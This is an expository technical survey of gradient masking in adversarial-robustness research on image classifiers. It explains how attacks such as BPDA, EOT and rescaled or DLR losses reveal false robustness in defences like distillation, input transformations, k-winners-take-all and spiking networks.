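The originally published version of the attack used the logits, and it failed for a different reason. It treats a change in any logit as equally important, even if the class has no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, this version does not change the pixel, although the increase in the least likely class's logit makes no practical difference to the probabilities. Distillation makes all the logits larger, and these irrelevant variations grow too.

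Carlini and Wagner went back to using the softmax, but divided the logits by T first, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of the digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They point out that the comparison isn't quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, the results give no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

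Carlini and Wagner's second paper attacked the logits directly, using the method from the previous section and versions of it for other distance measures. These attacks produced the chosen wrong answer every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the original evaluation, raising the temperature had cut the success rate of the attack used there from 91% to 24% and then to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so raising the temperature had made the original attack less successful but left adversarial examples about as close as before.

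"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concludes that defensive distillation added almost no value, though its CIFAR-10 results show a small benefit. With randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the average largest change to any pixel that the attack needed from 0.013 to 0.023, or from about 3 brightness steps to 6. That is still within the usual budget of 8 steps and far from the near-immunity first reported.

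In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner broke distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. An adversarial example made on one network often fools another, which is called *transfer*. They attacked an undefended network, raising κ to require a larger lead for the wrong class, and tested the resulting examples on a second network. When the second network was also undefended, nearly all the examples transferred once κ reached about 20. When it was distilled, transfer required a higher κ but still reached 100% at a κ of 40. They argue that any real defence has to stop transfer, since otherwise an attacker can make the examples on a network that is easier to attack.

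### The FGSM puzzle

Carlini and Wagner report that dividing the logits by T repaired the other attacks on distilled networks, but not FGSM. It should have repaired FGSM too, because FGSM fails on a distilled network when the gradients are zero. They write that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon."

The repaired gradient may have been correct but useful only close to the original image. FGSM takes one step, while the attacks that succeeded recomputed the gradient repeatedly. Even on undefended MNIST networks, a single step reached a randomly chosen target 42% of the time, compared with 100% for the iterative version. This explanation would mean that distilled networks are more curved than ordinary ones, which is a separate form of masking from underflow, but neither paper tests it.

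### Saturation inside the network

The same thing can happen in any layer whose units saturate. Nayebi and Ganguli proposed saturation as a defence in *Biologically Inspired Protection of Deep Networks from Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They reasoned that if networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, training could protect them by pushing units onto the flat parts of their activation functions, where a small change in input has little effect. Their saturated networks did very well against gradient-based attacks on MNIST.

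Brendel and Bethge replied in a comment on the paper the same year. They found that the attacks had failed because of numerical limitations in computing the gradients, and that a simple stabilisation of the gradients made the attacks succeed.

The sigmoid shows how such a failure can arise. Its slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output. If the input is 20, the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but s rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the formula gives zero. Writing the slope as e⁻²⁰/(1 + e⁻²⁰)² gives the right answer in the same arithmetic, because it never subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With several saturated layers, the product of the slopes can still underflow. Five such slopes multiply to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a sixth gives zero. The attacker can prevent this by scaling the gradient back up between layers, since a common positive factor doesn't change the sign of any component.

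Saturated units are less sensitive to small changes, so saturation could make a network more robust. But Brendel and Bethge concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical effect.

### Losses that ignore the scale

Dividing by T is easy for an attacker who knows T. A more general remedy is to leave out the softmax and maximise the difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one:

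max{zᵢ : i ≠ k} − zₖ

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. Its gradient always gives the largest wrong-class logit a weight of 1, however confident the network is, and the loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. The loss still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking here too.

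Their own *difference of logits ratio* loss, or DLR, removes the scale. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on,

DLR = −(zₖ − max{zᵢ : i ≠ k}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, this loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −100/200, which is the same value, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it either. While the network classifies the picture correctly, the loss stays between −1 and 0. The denominator favours points where the second-highest logit is close to the highest and well above the third, which is what an attacker wants.

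A targeted version replaces the closest wrong class in the numerator with a chosen wrong class. It needs a different denominator, z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. With the original denominator, if the target ranked third, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would be stuck at −1.

To show why the scale of the logits matters, Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without rescaling, nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack achieved almost nothing. Rescaling alone made the attack far more effective. In their full tests, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, but anyone who relied on cross-entropy alone would have credited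 the network with nearly twice its real robustness.

The logit difference and DLR give similar results on most networks. Over the 43 models in one comparison, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 49.46% with the logit difference and 48.53% with DLR. But on individual models, the logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR, and never more than 5 points better.

### When larger logits help the attacker

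Dividing the logits is sometimes the wrong correction. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training*, or GAIRAT, trains a network on adversarial examples and gives more weight to images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in few steps. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack, and GAIRAT's robust accuracy dropped to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on the standard network, where robust accuracy rose to 52.61%. With each network tested under whichever attack was stronger against it, GAIRAT went from seven points ahead to about three behind. Running PGD for longer would not have uncovered this, since 200 small steps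 had made little difference in GAIRAT's original evaluation.

Restoring a vanished gradient can't explain Hitaj and colleagues' result, although they say it does and cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment. That experiment divided the logits, whereas Hitaj and colleagues multiplied them, which makes saturation worse. A more likely explanation is that GAIRAT's logits are too close together. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum over all the wrong classes, and when the probabilities are nearly even, the closest wrong class gets little more weight than the others.

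Imagine ten classes, with a logit of 0.5 for the correct class, 0.3 for the closest rival and 0 for the other eight. The rival gets about 14% of the weight on wrong classes, and the other eight share 86%. The attack spends most of its effort on classes that are further behind. Multiply the logits by 10, and the rival gets about 72%. (Hitaj and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it does fit the direction of their result.)

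Label smoothing deliberately keeps logits small. The network trains on labels that assign 1 − δ to the correct class, rather than 100%, and divide δ among the other classes. Very large gaps between the correct class's logit and the others then increase the training loss, so training discourages them.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, proposed this as a cheap substitute for adversarial training. If the network is roughly linear, the budget an attacker needs to make class i overtake class k is

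ε ≈ (zₖ − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzᵢ‖₁

where the denominator adds up the sizes of all the pixel derivatives of the lead. The formula gives another reason why large logits offer no protection, since multiplying them by 100 multiplies both the top and the bottom. Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training shrinks the lead, but shrinks the derivatives much more, so the ratio rises. They tried to copy this by penalising large leads directly.

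Label smoothing alone made networks slightly less robust, but it seemed to work very well when combined with random noise on the training images. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way, or with a related penalty on large logits in place of smoothing, kept about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

The ratio depends on the slope at the picture, so it would be misleadingly high if the loss were flat there and steep a little further out. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a network to show that smoothing can produce false robustness. They trained it on single-step adversarial examples, each starting from a large random change. Without smoothing, 20 steps of PGD reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. Increasing only δ, to 0.75, raised that accuracy to about 75%. Most of the effect disappeared when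 they trained on ten-step adversarial examples. This doesn't refute the result of Shafahi and colleagues, who used random noise rather than single-step examples, but it is a reason not to rely on PGD figures for heavily smoothed networks.

Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothed labels weaken the gradients during training, which leaves the loss smooth only near the training data. Their proof doesn't hold in general. The gradient for a logit is the probability minus the label, so if the network puts 99% on the correct class, the gradient is −0.01 with an ordinary label but 0.74 with a smoothed label of 0.25, which is larger in magnitude. The experiment is better evidence. The uneven weighting in the GAIRAT example may also contribute, since a network that matched its labels perfectly at a δ of 0.75 would put 25% on the correct class and about 8% on each of the others, a logit lead of only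 1.1.

Published defences had the same weakness. Naseer and colleagues point to several that used heavy smoothing, including feature scattering, whose reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.6%. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 64.42% with a cross-entropy attack but 37.29% with a targeted DLR attack.

### Choosing the scale at every step

An attacker can keep logits from being too large or too small for cross-entropy by rescaling them at each step. An earlier loss by Yu and Xu, MIFPE (for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), divides all the logits by the gap between the largest two before applying cross-entropy. The softmax therefore always receives a gap of 1, whether the original gap was 0.2 or 500. The attack treats the original gap as a constant when it computes the gradient.

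Yu and colleagues asked whether 1 is the best value for the rescaled lead, t. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to t(1 − pₖ). A larger t strengthens the signal directly, but also makes the network more confident, which shrinks 1 − pₖ. With only two classes, the product is t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at a t of about 1.28. A t of 1 already gives 97% of that maximum, so a better t gains little in this case. Their new loss, T-MIFPE, computes the best t from the current logits before every step, using a different rule once the network has made a mistake.

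The table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under 100-step PGD attacks with different losses. The networks are from Atzmon and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. The last column shows the result of a much longer set of attacks.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Longer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
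| Atzmon | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Gowal | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Ding | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Zhang | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |

Atzmon's network is the clear case of saturation. Every alternative to cross-entropy removed most of its false robustness, and the simple logit difference did as well as any other loss. On the networks of Ding and Zhang, however, the logit difference and DLR did worse than cross-entropy, perhaps because they ignore most of the wrong classes. The two rescaled losses use all the classes and beat cross-entropy on all four networks.

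Yu and colleagues take this consistent improvement as evidence that floating-point error is the basic flaw in cross-entropy attacks. This is convincing for Atzmon's network but harder to tell for the others, where the improvement is two points or less. Rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes, which could help the attack even without floating-point error.

The measured robust accuracy of Ding's network was between seven and nine points too high under every loss in the table. Croce and Hein had found a similar overestimate in another network that Ding and colleagues trained. Its robust accuracy was 50.26% against an attack using ordinary DLR with five random restarts, but 41.74% against one using the targeted version on each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

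## What happens when part of the network is discrete or has no derivative?

More careful arithmetic can recover the small slope of a saturated function, but it can't help with rounding. As with Goodfellow's staircase, the derivative of rounding is zero on every flat stretch and undefined at every jump. The same is true of a threshold unit that outputs 1 or 0, and of selection, such as reporting which class has the highest score, because the reported class stays the same until another class's score overtakes it. If every path from the pixels to the loss passes through such a step, the input gradient is zero.

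An attacker can do without the derivative. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but the attacker can change each pixel by several brightness steps. Discrete functions respond to changes of that size, so the attacker only needs to estimate the direction in which they respond.

### A stand-in for the missing slope

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest quarter before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. A pixel of 0.62 becomes 0.5, and the slope of the rounding there is zero. The attacker can still backpropagate through the classifier to the rounded pixel, and might find that the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the attacker treats the slope of the rounding as 1, the same derivative applies to the original pixel. Increasing the original pixel by 0.05 brings it to 0.67, which rounds to 0.75, so the classifier's input changes by 0.25.

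This trick is the *straight-through estimator*, which researchers already used to train networks with discrete units. It works even when a single step has no effect. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.52 may move to 0.57, 0.62 and then 0.67, with only the third step changing the classifier's input.

A slope of 1 is the staircase's average slope, though not its slope at any single point. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attack raises each by the usual budget of 8/255. About 385 of them cross a threshold and jump by 0.25, while the others round to the same value as before. The average change after rounding is still 8/255.

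Athalye and colleagues generalised the trick into *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA:

1. Find a smooth function g whose output is close to that of the discrete step.
2. Run the defended network forwards exactly as it is, and store the intermediate values.
3. Work back from the loss as usual, but use the derivative of g at the discrete step.
4. Change the input with an ordinary attack step, such as one from PGD, and return to step 2.

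The straight-through estimator is the case g(x) = x. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. BPDA can also help when a layer has a derivative that isn't very useful.

The attacker normally uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. If the attacker used it on the forward pass too, the classifier in the example would receive 0.62, a value it never receives in the defended network. The attacker would then be attacking an undefended network and hoping that the result transferred to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one discrete defence, and completely ineffective against a defence that cleans the picture with a generative model.

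BPDA fails when the slope of the stand-in function g has the wrong sign or is close to zero. If the defence also inverted the picture, turning 0.62 into 0.38 before rounding, a slope of 1 would push every pixel the wrong way, and the attacker would need g(x) = 1 − x, which has a slope of −1. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust, because the attacker may have chosen a bad g.

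### Compressing and rebuilding the picture

Guo and colleagues proposed several ways to alter a picture before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. Bit-depth reduction allows fewer brightness levels, as in the rounding example. JPEG compression describes small blocks of the picture as mixtures of patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. *Total variance minimisation* drops random pixels and fills in the gaps so that the picture is smooth. *Image quilting* rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

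The strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy in the original evaluation. Guo and colleagues had not managed to attack them with full access, and credited this partly to random choices that the attacker can't see.

Athalye and colleagues used the straight-through estimator against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. For the other two defences, they combined BPDA with averaging over the random choices, a method that the next section explains. Against the strongest defence, at the smallest perturbation budget in the original evaluation, accuracy fell to 0% and the network predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class every time.

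The identity is a natural stand-in here because a transformation has to leave the picture recognisable to the classifier. A defender could choose a transformation that changes the picture more, but would probably lose accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues proposed *thermometer encoding* to remove the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each brightness value with a row of binary digits, one per threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. The network then learns a separate weight for each digit, so its response to brightness need not follow a straight line.

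The identity can't stand in for this function, which turns one number into ten. For the digit with threshold k/10, Athalye and colleagues used

g(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

Rounding g up to a whole number gives the original digit. Their paper says to round down, which must be a mistake, because that would give 0 for nearly every digit. The slope of g is 1 for digits that are on and 0 for digits that are off, so at 0.66 the attack adds up the derivatives for the first six digits. This is a crude approximation, since a small change in brightness could flip only the sixth or the seventh digit, but it was good enough for the attack to work.

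Buckman and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for discrete inputs and a perturbation budget of 0.031. They reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these to 0% and 30%. Even at half the budget, it reduced the accuracy of the encoding alone to 1%.

Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so adding thermometer encoding made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training on examples from a weak attack, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one. The original evaluation had already shown a warning sign. Adversarial examples from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the network cut it only to 80%.

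### Keeping only the largest activations

The defences described so far put the discrete step at the front of the network, where an attack needs only one stand-in for it. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, put one in every layer. They openly aimed to make a network's adversarial examples hard to find, asking whether these could be "evasive rather than eliminated".

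The *k-winners-take-all* activation replaces the ReLU and keeps only the k largest outputs of a whole layer, setting the others to zero. Suppose three units output 3, 2 and 1.99, and k is 2. The layer passes on 3, 2 and 0. If the third output rises by 0.02, the layer passes on 3, 0 and 2.01. With weights of +1 and −1 on the second and third units, their combined contribution to the next layer jumps from 2 to −2.01. The gradient did not indicate this jump, because the third unit had a slope of zero.

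Xiao and colleagues proved that these jumps are dense in the space of inputs. For a layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the input change that will, with high probability, alter which units win. They also argue that jumps are sparse in the space of weights, so ordinary training still works. In their experiments, k-winners-take-all networks did better than ReLU networks under PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack and other white-box attacks, with or without adversarial training.

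They claimed that this went beyond obfuscation because it left the gradient undefined, but "shattered gradients" already covers gradients that don't exist. The network also does have a gradient at almost every point, because it is linear when the set of winners is fixed. However, this gradient describes the network only within a tiny region.

Their argument against BPDA is better. They knew of no smooth approximation to the activation, and the errors from using one in every layer would build up. But an attacker doesn't have to approximate the network layer by layer. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and describe it as intentionally designed to mask gradients.

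Averaging the network's output over small random changes to the input smooths out such jumps. In the rounding example, suppose uniform random noise of up to 0.125 in either direction is added to a pixel of 0.62. The pixel then rounds to 0.5 with probability 52% and to 0.75 with probability 48%, so the average is 0.62. Likewise, a pixel of 0.67 averages to 0.67. Averaging turns the staircase into a straight line with a slope of 1, which is the slope the straight-through estimator assumes.

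The attacker has to average the outputs, however, and then measure how the average changes. Averaging the gradients would not work, because the slope is zero on every flat stretch of the staircase, so the average would be zero too. For a k-winners-take-all network, the attacker can compare the average loss around two nearby points without backpropagating. This takes many runs of the network for each step, but Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack doesn't make a network more robust.

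### Binarised and quantised networks

Some networks are discrete to save memory and energy rather than for security. A *binarised* network restricts its weights, its activations or both to two values, usually −1 and +1. A *quantised* network allows a few more levels.

An attack can still compute a useful input gradient when only the weights are discrete, because it holds the weights fixed and backpropagation can multiply by −1 as easily as by −0.83. Discrete activations hide the gradient because the function that outputs −1 or +1 is flat on both sides of zero.

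Designers need gradients to train these networks, so they usually use a straight-through estimator. A common version uses a slope of 1 when a unit's input is between −1 and 1, and a slope of 0 outside that range. An attacker who reuses it gets no gradient through a unit whose input is 1.2, even if an attack could push that input below zero and flip the unit's output. The attacker can use a wider range instead.

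Binarised networks can also have the saturation problem from the previous section. If the last layer adds up 1,000 inputs of −1 or +1 with weights of −1 or +1, the logits may be large. Even if the signs are random, two logits typically differ by about 45. Unless a further layer scales the logits down, the attacker may need to rescale them as well as replace the activation's slope.

### Spiking networks

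The units of a *spiking* network loosely imitate neurons in the brain by sending each other pulses over several time steps. Each unit has a *membrane potential* that grows with incoming signals and leaks away over time. When the potential passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets.

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1, keeps half its potential from one step to the next, and receives an input of 0.6 at each step. Its potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so over four steps it fires once, on the third. An input of 0.61 also makes it fire once, but an input of 0.7 makes it fire twice.

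Training replaces the threshold's missing derivative with a *surrogate gradient*, a smooth bump centred on the threshold. The forward pass still uses real spikes, so an attack with surrogate gradients is BPDA applied to every unit at every time step.

Training works with surrogate derivatives of many shapes, but *Attacking the Spike* (2022) points out that attacks depend on accurate gradients and that wrong estimates lead to gradient masking. Training probably tolerates inaccurate gradients better because it averages the errors over many thousands of pictures, while an attack uses only one. A surrogate that trains a network well may therefore work poorly for attacking it.

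*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) names three early studies, from 2020 to 2022, that attacked only with the surrogate gradient used in training. It proposes repeating the attack with several surrogates. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) adopts this test, counting an attack on an image as successful if any surrogate fools the network. It also adds Auto-PGD and a black-box attack called Square.

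Other attacks move further from the training method. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, observed that layers communicate mostly through their units' firing rates. They took derivatives of the average rates and ignored the timing of individual spikes. Their attack beat the usual surrogate-gradient attack and was less sensitive to the neurons' settings.

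The attacker doesn't need to know which surrogate the designer used, since the finished network classifies pictures without one. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who doesn't know the original surrogate and fits a new one to the potentials inside the target network. It reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet.

Some spiking networks learn from local signals sent back through random connections, and these signals work poorly as gradients for an attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes an attack on such networks that backpropagates through a separate surrogate model.

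### How wide should the surrogate be?

A narrow surrogate is close to the true derivative of a threshold, which is zero nearly everywhere, so it gives almost no signal for units far from firing. A wide one reaches those units but is less accurate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, worked out how to set the width for each unit separately. One of their surrogates is

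g(u) = α / (2[1 + (παu/2)²])

where u is the distance between the potential and the threshold, and a larger α makes the bump narrower. The total area under g is 1. They measure how far the gradient has vanished at a distance u by the share of this area that is closer to the threshold than u. For the true derivative, that share is 1 at any distance above zero.

They proved that the average share stays below a chosen limit if α is small enough relative to the unit's average distance from the threshold. With a limit of 0.87, the rule comes to

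α ≈ 3.07 / (average distance)

A unit that is typically 0.1 from the threshold gets an α of about 31, and a unit typically 2 away gets about 1.5. At a distance of 2, the smaller α gives a slope about 19 times as steep as the larger α does. The attack updates each unit's average as the picture changes, and Wang and colleagues search for the limit that works best.

Even with these gradients, PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of iterations when attacking robustly trained networks. Wang and colleagues therefore designed another optimiser, which uses momentum and limits how much any pixel can change in one step. Combining it with the gradients raised attack success rates across several training methods, architectures and types of neuron. They conclude that earlier work had "significantly overestimated" the robustness of spiking networks. A robustness figure based on a few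 steps of PGD with a single surrogate is therefore hard to accept.

### Recent claims of robustness

Several recent defences for spiking networks try to make gradients small or sparse. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2024) found that spiking networks withstand large random changes to the input but not small adversarial ones, and proved that the sparsity of the gradient limits the gap between the two. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) suggests that sparse gradients contribute to robustness by weakening gradient-based attacks.

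That explanation would fit gradient masking equally well. The true gradient of a threshold is zero almost everywhere, so a small or sparse gradient in a spiking network partly reflects the choice of surrogate gradient, and an attacker can choose a different one.

*MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further with a training method that penalises potentials where the surrogate slope is nonzero. That slope is a triangular function that reaches zero at a distance of 1 from the threshold, so training pushes units to where an attacker using the same triangle gets no gradient through them. A unit at a distance of 1.5 has a slope of 0 under this surrogate but about 0.17 under a triangle three times as wide.

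Keeping units far from their thresholds could also produce real robustness, since it takes a larger change in a unit's input to change its output. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy against seven-step PGD rose from 0.88% to 20.55%. With adversarial training as well, it rose from 22.95% to 33.38%.

Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking. They ran a second version of PGD using gradients based on firing rates, which don't depend on the triangular surrogate. Accuracy was 27.18% under this attack, higher than the 20.55% under the surrogate attack. They also tried larger perturbation budgets, more steps and attacks transferred from an undefended network. On CIFAR-100 with random noise, their network was 53.01% accurate, compared with 24.73% for the baseline. Gradient masking can't explain that improvement, because random noise doesn't use gradients.

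Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, as Liu and colleagues' observation shows. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, as the budget grew, and they count this as passing the test that an unlimited attack should always succeed. A fully successful attack would leave 0%, because it can make the network give a wrong answer for every picture. They did not report testing the same network with wider surrogates, Auto-PGD or the adaptive attack of Wang and colleagues. The network is probably somewhat more stable than the baseline, but its robust accuracy could be well below 20.55%.

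In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked spiking networks that locate objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD reduced a standard accuracy score for one network, EMS-YOLO, from 0.528 to 0.042, although the network still reported more than 70% as many objects as before. A stronger attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, removed 89% of the detections, but the accuracy score was slightly higher than under PGD, at 0.056.

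A stronger attack doing less damage can be a sign of obfuscated gradients. Kang and Baek argue that it isn't one here, partly because taking more steps removed more detections. Their argument is limited but seems right, because the attack was designed to lower the network's confidence in its detections, not its accuracy score, and Auto-PGD was better at lowering that confidence.

However, the ten-step attack looks poorly optimised. It removed 75.4% of detections with a budget of 2 brightness steps, 72.2% with 4 and only 29.0% with 8. The largest budget allows every change that the smallest does, so a good attack should remove at least about as many detections with 8 as with 2. Kang and Baek treat the surviving false detections as a property of this kind of network, but poor optimisation of a discontinuous loss may partly explain them. Either way, binary spikes did not protect the network's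 accuracy.

Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a defence for ordinary networks and concedes that its design obfuscates gradients. The defence replaces the last layer of an adversarially trained network with a step that compares each picture's features with a *prototype* for each class and chooses the nearest. The prototypes combine stored averages from the training data with averages over the current batch of pictures, which are grouped by the original classifier's predictions. This grouping is discrete, so a small change to a picture can move it to another group and shift the prototypes abruptly.

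An early version relied only on the batch averages, and Wang found that its apparent robustness was an artefact. Replacing the discrete choice with a very sharp softmax would not have revealed this, because such a softmax saturates, which makes its derivative nearly zero.

Wang argues that BPDA alone can't handle the jumps in the forward pass. Wang therefore builds adversarial examples on two substitutes, the original classifier and a version of the defence that uses soft group membership in both the forward and backward passes. Wang tests these examples on the real defence, also runs the black-box Square attack, and reports the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.8% on one network, from 74.1% to 76.4% on another, and from 58.0% to 63.6% on the weakest. On CIFAR-100, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

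This evaluation is more careful than most, but the comparison still favours the defence. The attacker has exact gradients for the original network but only substitute gradients for the defended one, so any weakness in the substitutes looks like extra robustness. Most of the gains are around two points, and changing only the loss moved several results in the previous section by more than that. A better test of these gains would be an attack that estimates the slope of the actual defence by averaging its outputs over small changes to its input, as described for k-winners-take-all.

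## What happens when the defence randomises or cleans the input?

Some defences use randomness so that the gradient differs every time someone computes it. Others use *purification*, which tries to remove the attacker's changes from the picture before classifying it, often with a long loop that the gradient has to travel back through. Purification with diffusion models, the most prominent recent defence of this kind, hinders the attacker with both randomness and a long loop.

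### Averaging over the random choices

A defence might resize each picture by a random amount or switch off a random selection of the network's units. The attacker knows how the defence makes these choices but can't predict the next one, so a gradient computed under one random choice applies to a version of the network that may never appear again.

Suppose a pixel's derivative varies across random draws, following a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging n independent draws leaves the mean at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 3/√n. With 9 draws, the standard deviation is 1 and the sign is right 84% of the time. With 100 draws, it is 0.3 and the sign is almost always right.

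*Expectation over transformation*, or EOT, applies this averaging to the whole gradient. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over the defence's random transformations t. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)))

At every step, the attacker draws n new transformations, backpropagates through each one, and averages the gradients. The first equality holds only if the loss varies smoothly with the picture for each draw. It fails for the previous section's example of rounding with added noise, and in such cases the attacker also needs BPDA.

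PGD does some averaging even with one draw per step. In the example, 100 steps would move the pixel the right way about 63 times and the wrong way about 37 times. With a step of one brightness level, that is more than enough to reach the edge of an 8-level budget. FGSM with one draw does no averaging, because it takes only one step.

### Dropping units and resizing pictures

*Stochastic activation pruning*, a defence by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off random units in every layer, with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs, and scales up the rest to compensate. Athalye and colleagues, who report that its designers tested it only with single-step attacks, used an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each step. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened because the defence divided by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced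 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with a budget of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031.

Xie and colleagues' defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge.

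But the attacker doesn't have to try every pattern, because the number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many patterns exist. Similarly, an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. With the fixed set, the attack could also find a perturbation that worked only on those few patterns. When it used new draws at every step, EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer every time.

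EOT should also work for a more general reason. A randomised classifier is useful only if it recognises ordinary pictures under nearly every draw, so its different versions have to compute similar functions, and their gradients tend to point in similar directions. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) calls this *gradient consensus* and tries to remove it by putting four small trainable filters in front of a classifier and training them so that the gradients through different filters are as unrelated as possible. It reports 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for one network on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255.

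That figure comes from an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filters. Guesmi and Shafique also claim gains against attacks with BPDA and EOT, but their theorem covers only perturbations that an attacker builds on one filter and transfers to the others. An EOT attacker uses all four filters. Suppose the four gradients have the same length and are all at right angles, as the training encourages. A step along their average still raises all four losses, each at half the rate of a step along its own gradient. Gradients pointing in opposite directions would cancel, but the training penalises those as heavily as identical ones. The filters are differentiable, which removes the need for BPDA, and Guesmi and Shafique argue that this avoids false robustness. But a differentiable defence can still have stochastic gradients.

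### Counting success when the answer varies

A randomised classifier may get the same picture right on one run and wrong on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator decides whether an attack succeeded. The table shows the chance that an attack counts as a success under four rules, for pictures with different per-run error rates. It assumes that the runs are independent and that every error on a picture gives the same wrong label.

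| Error chance per run | Single run wrong | Any of ten wrong | More than half of ten wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.01% | Below 0.0001% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 60% | 99.99% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

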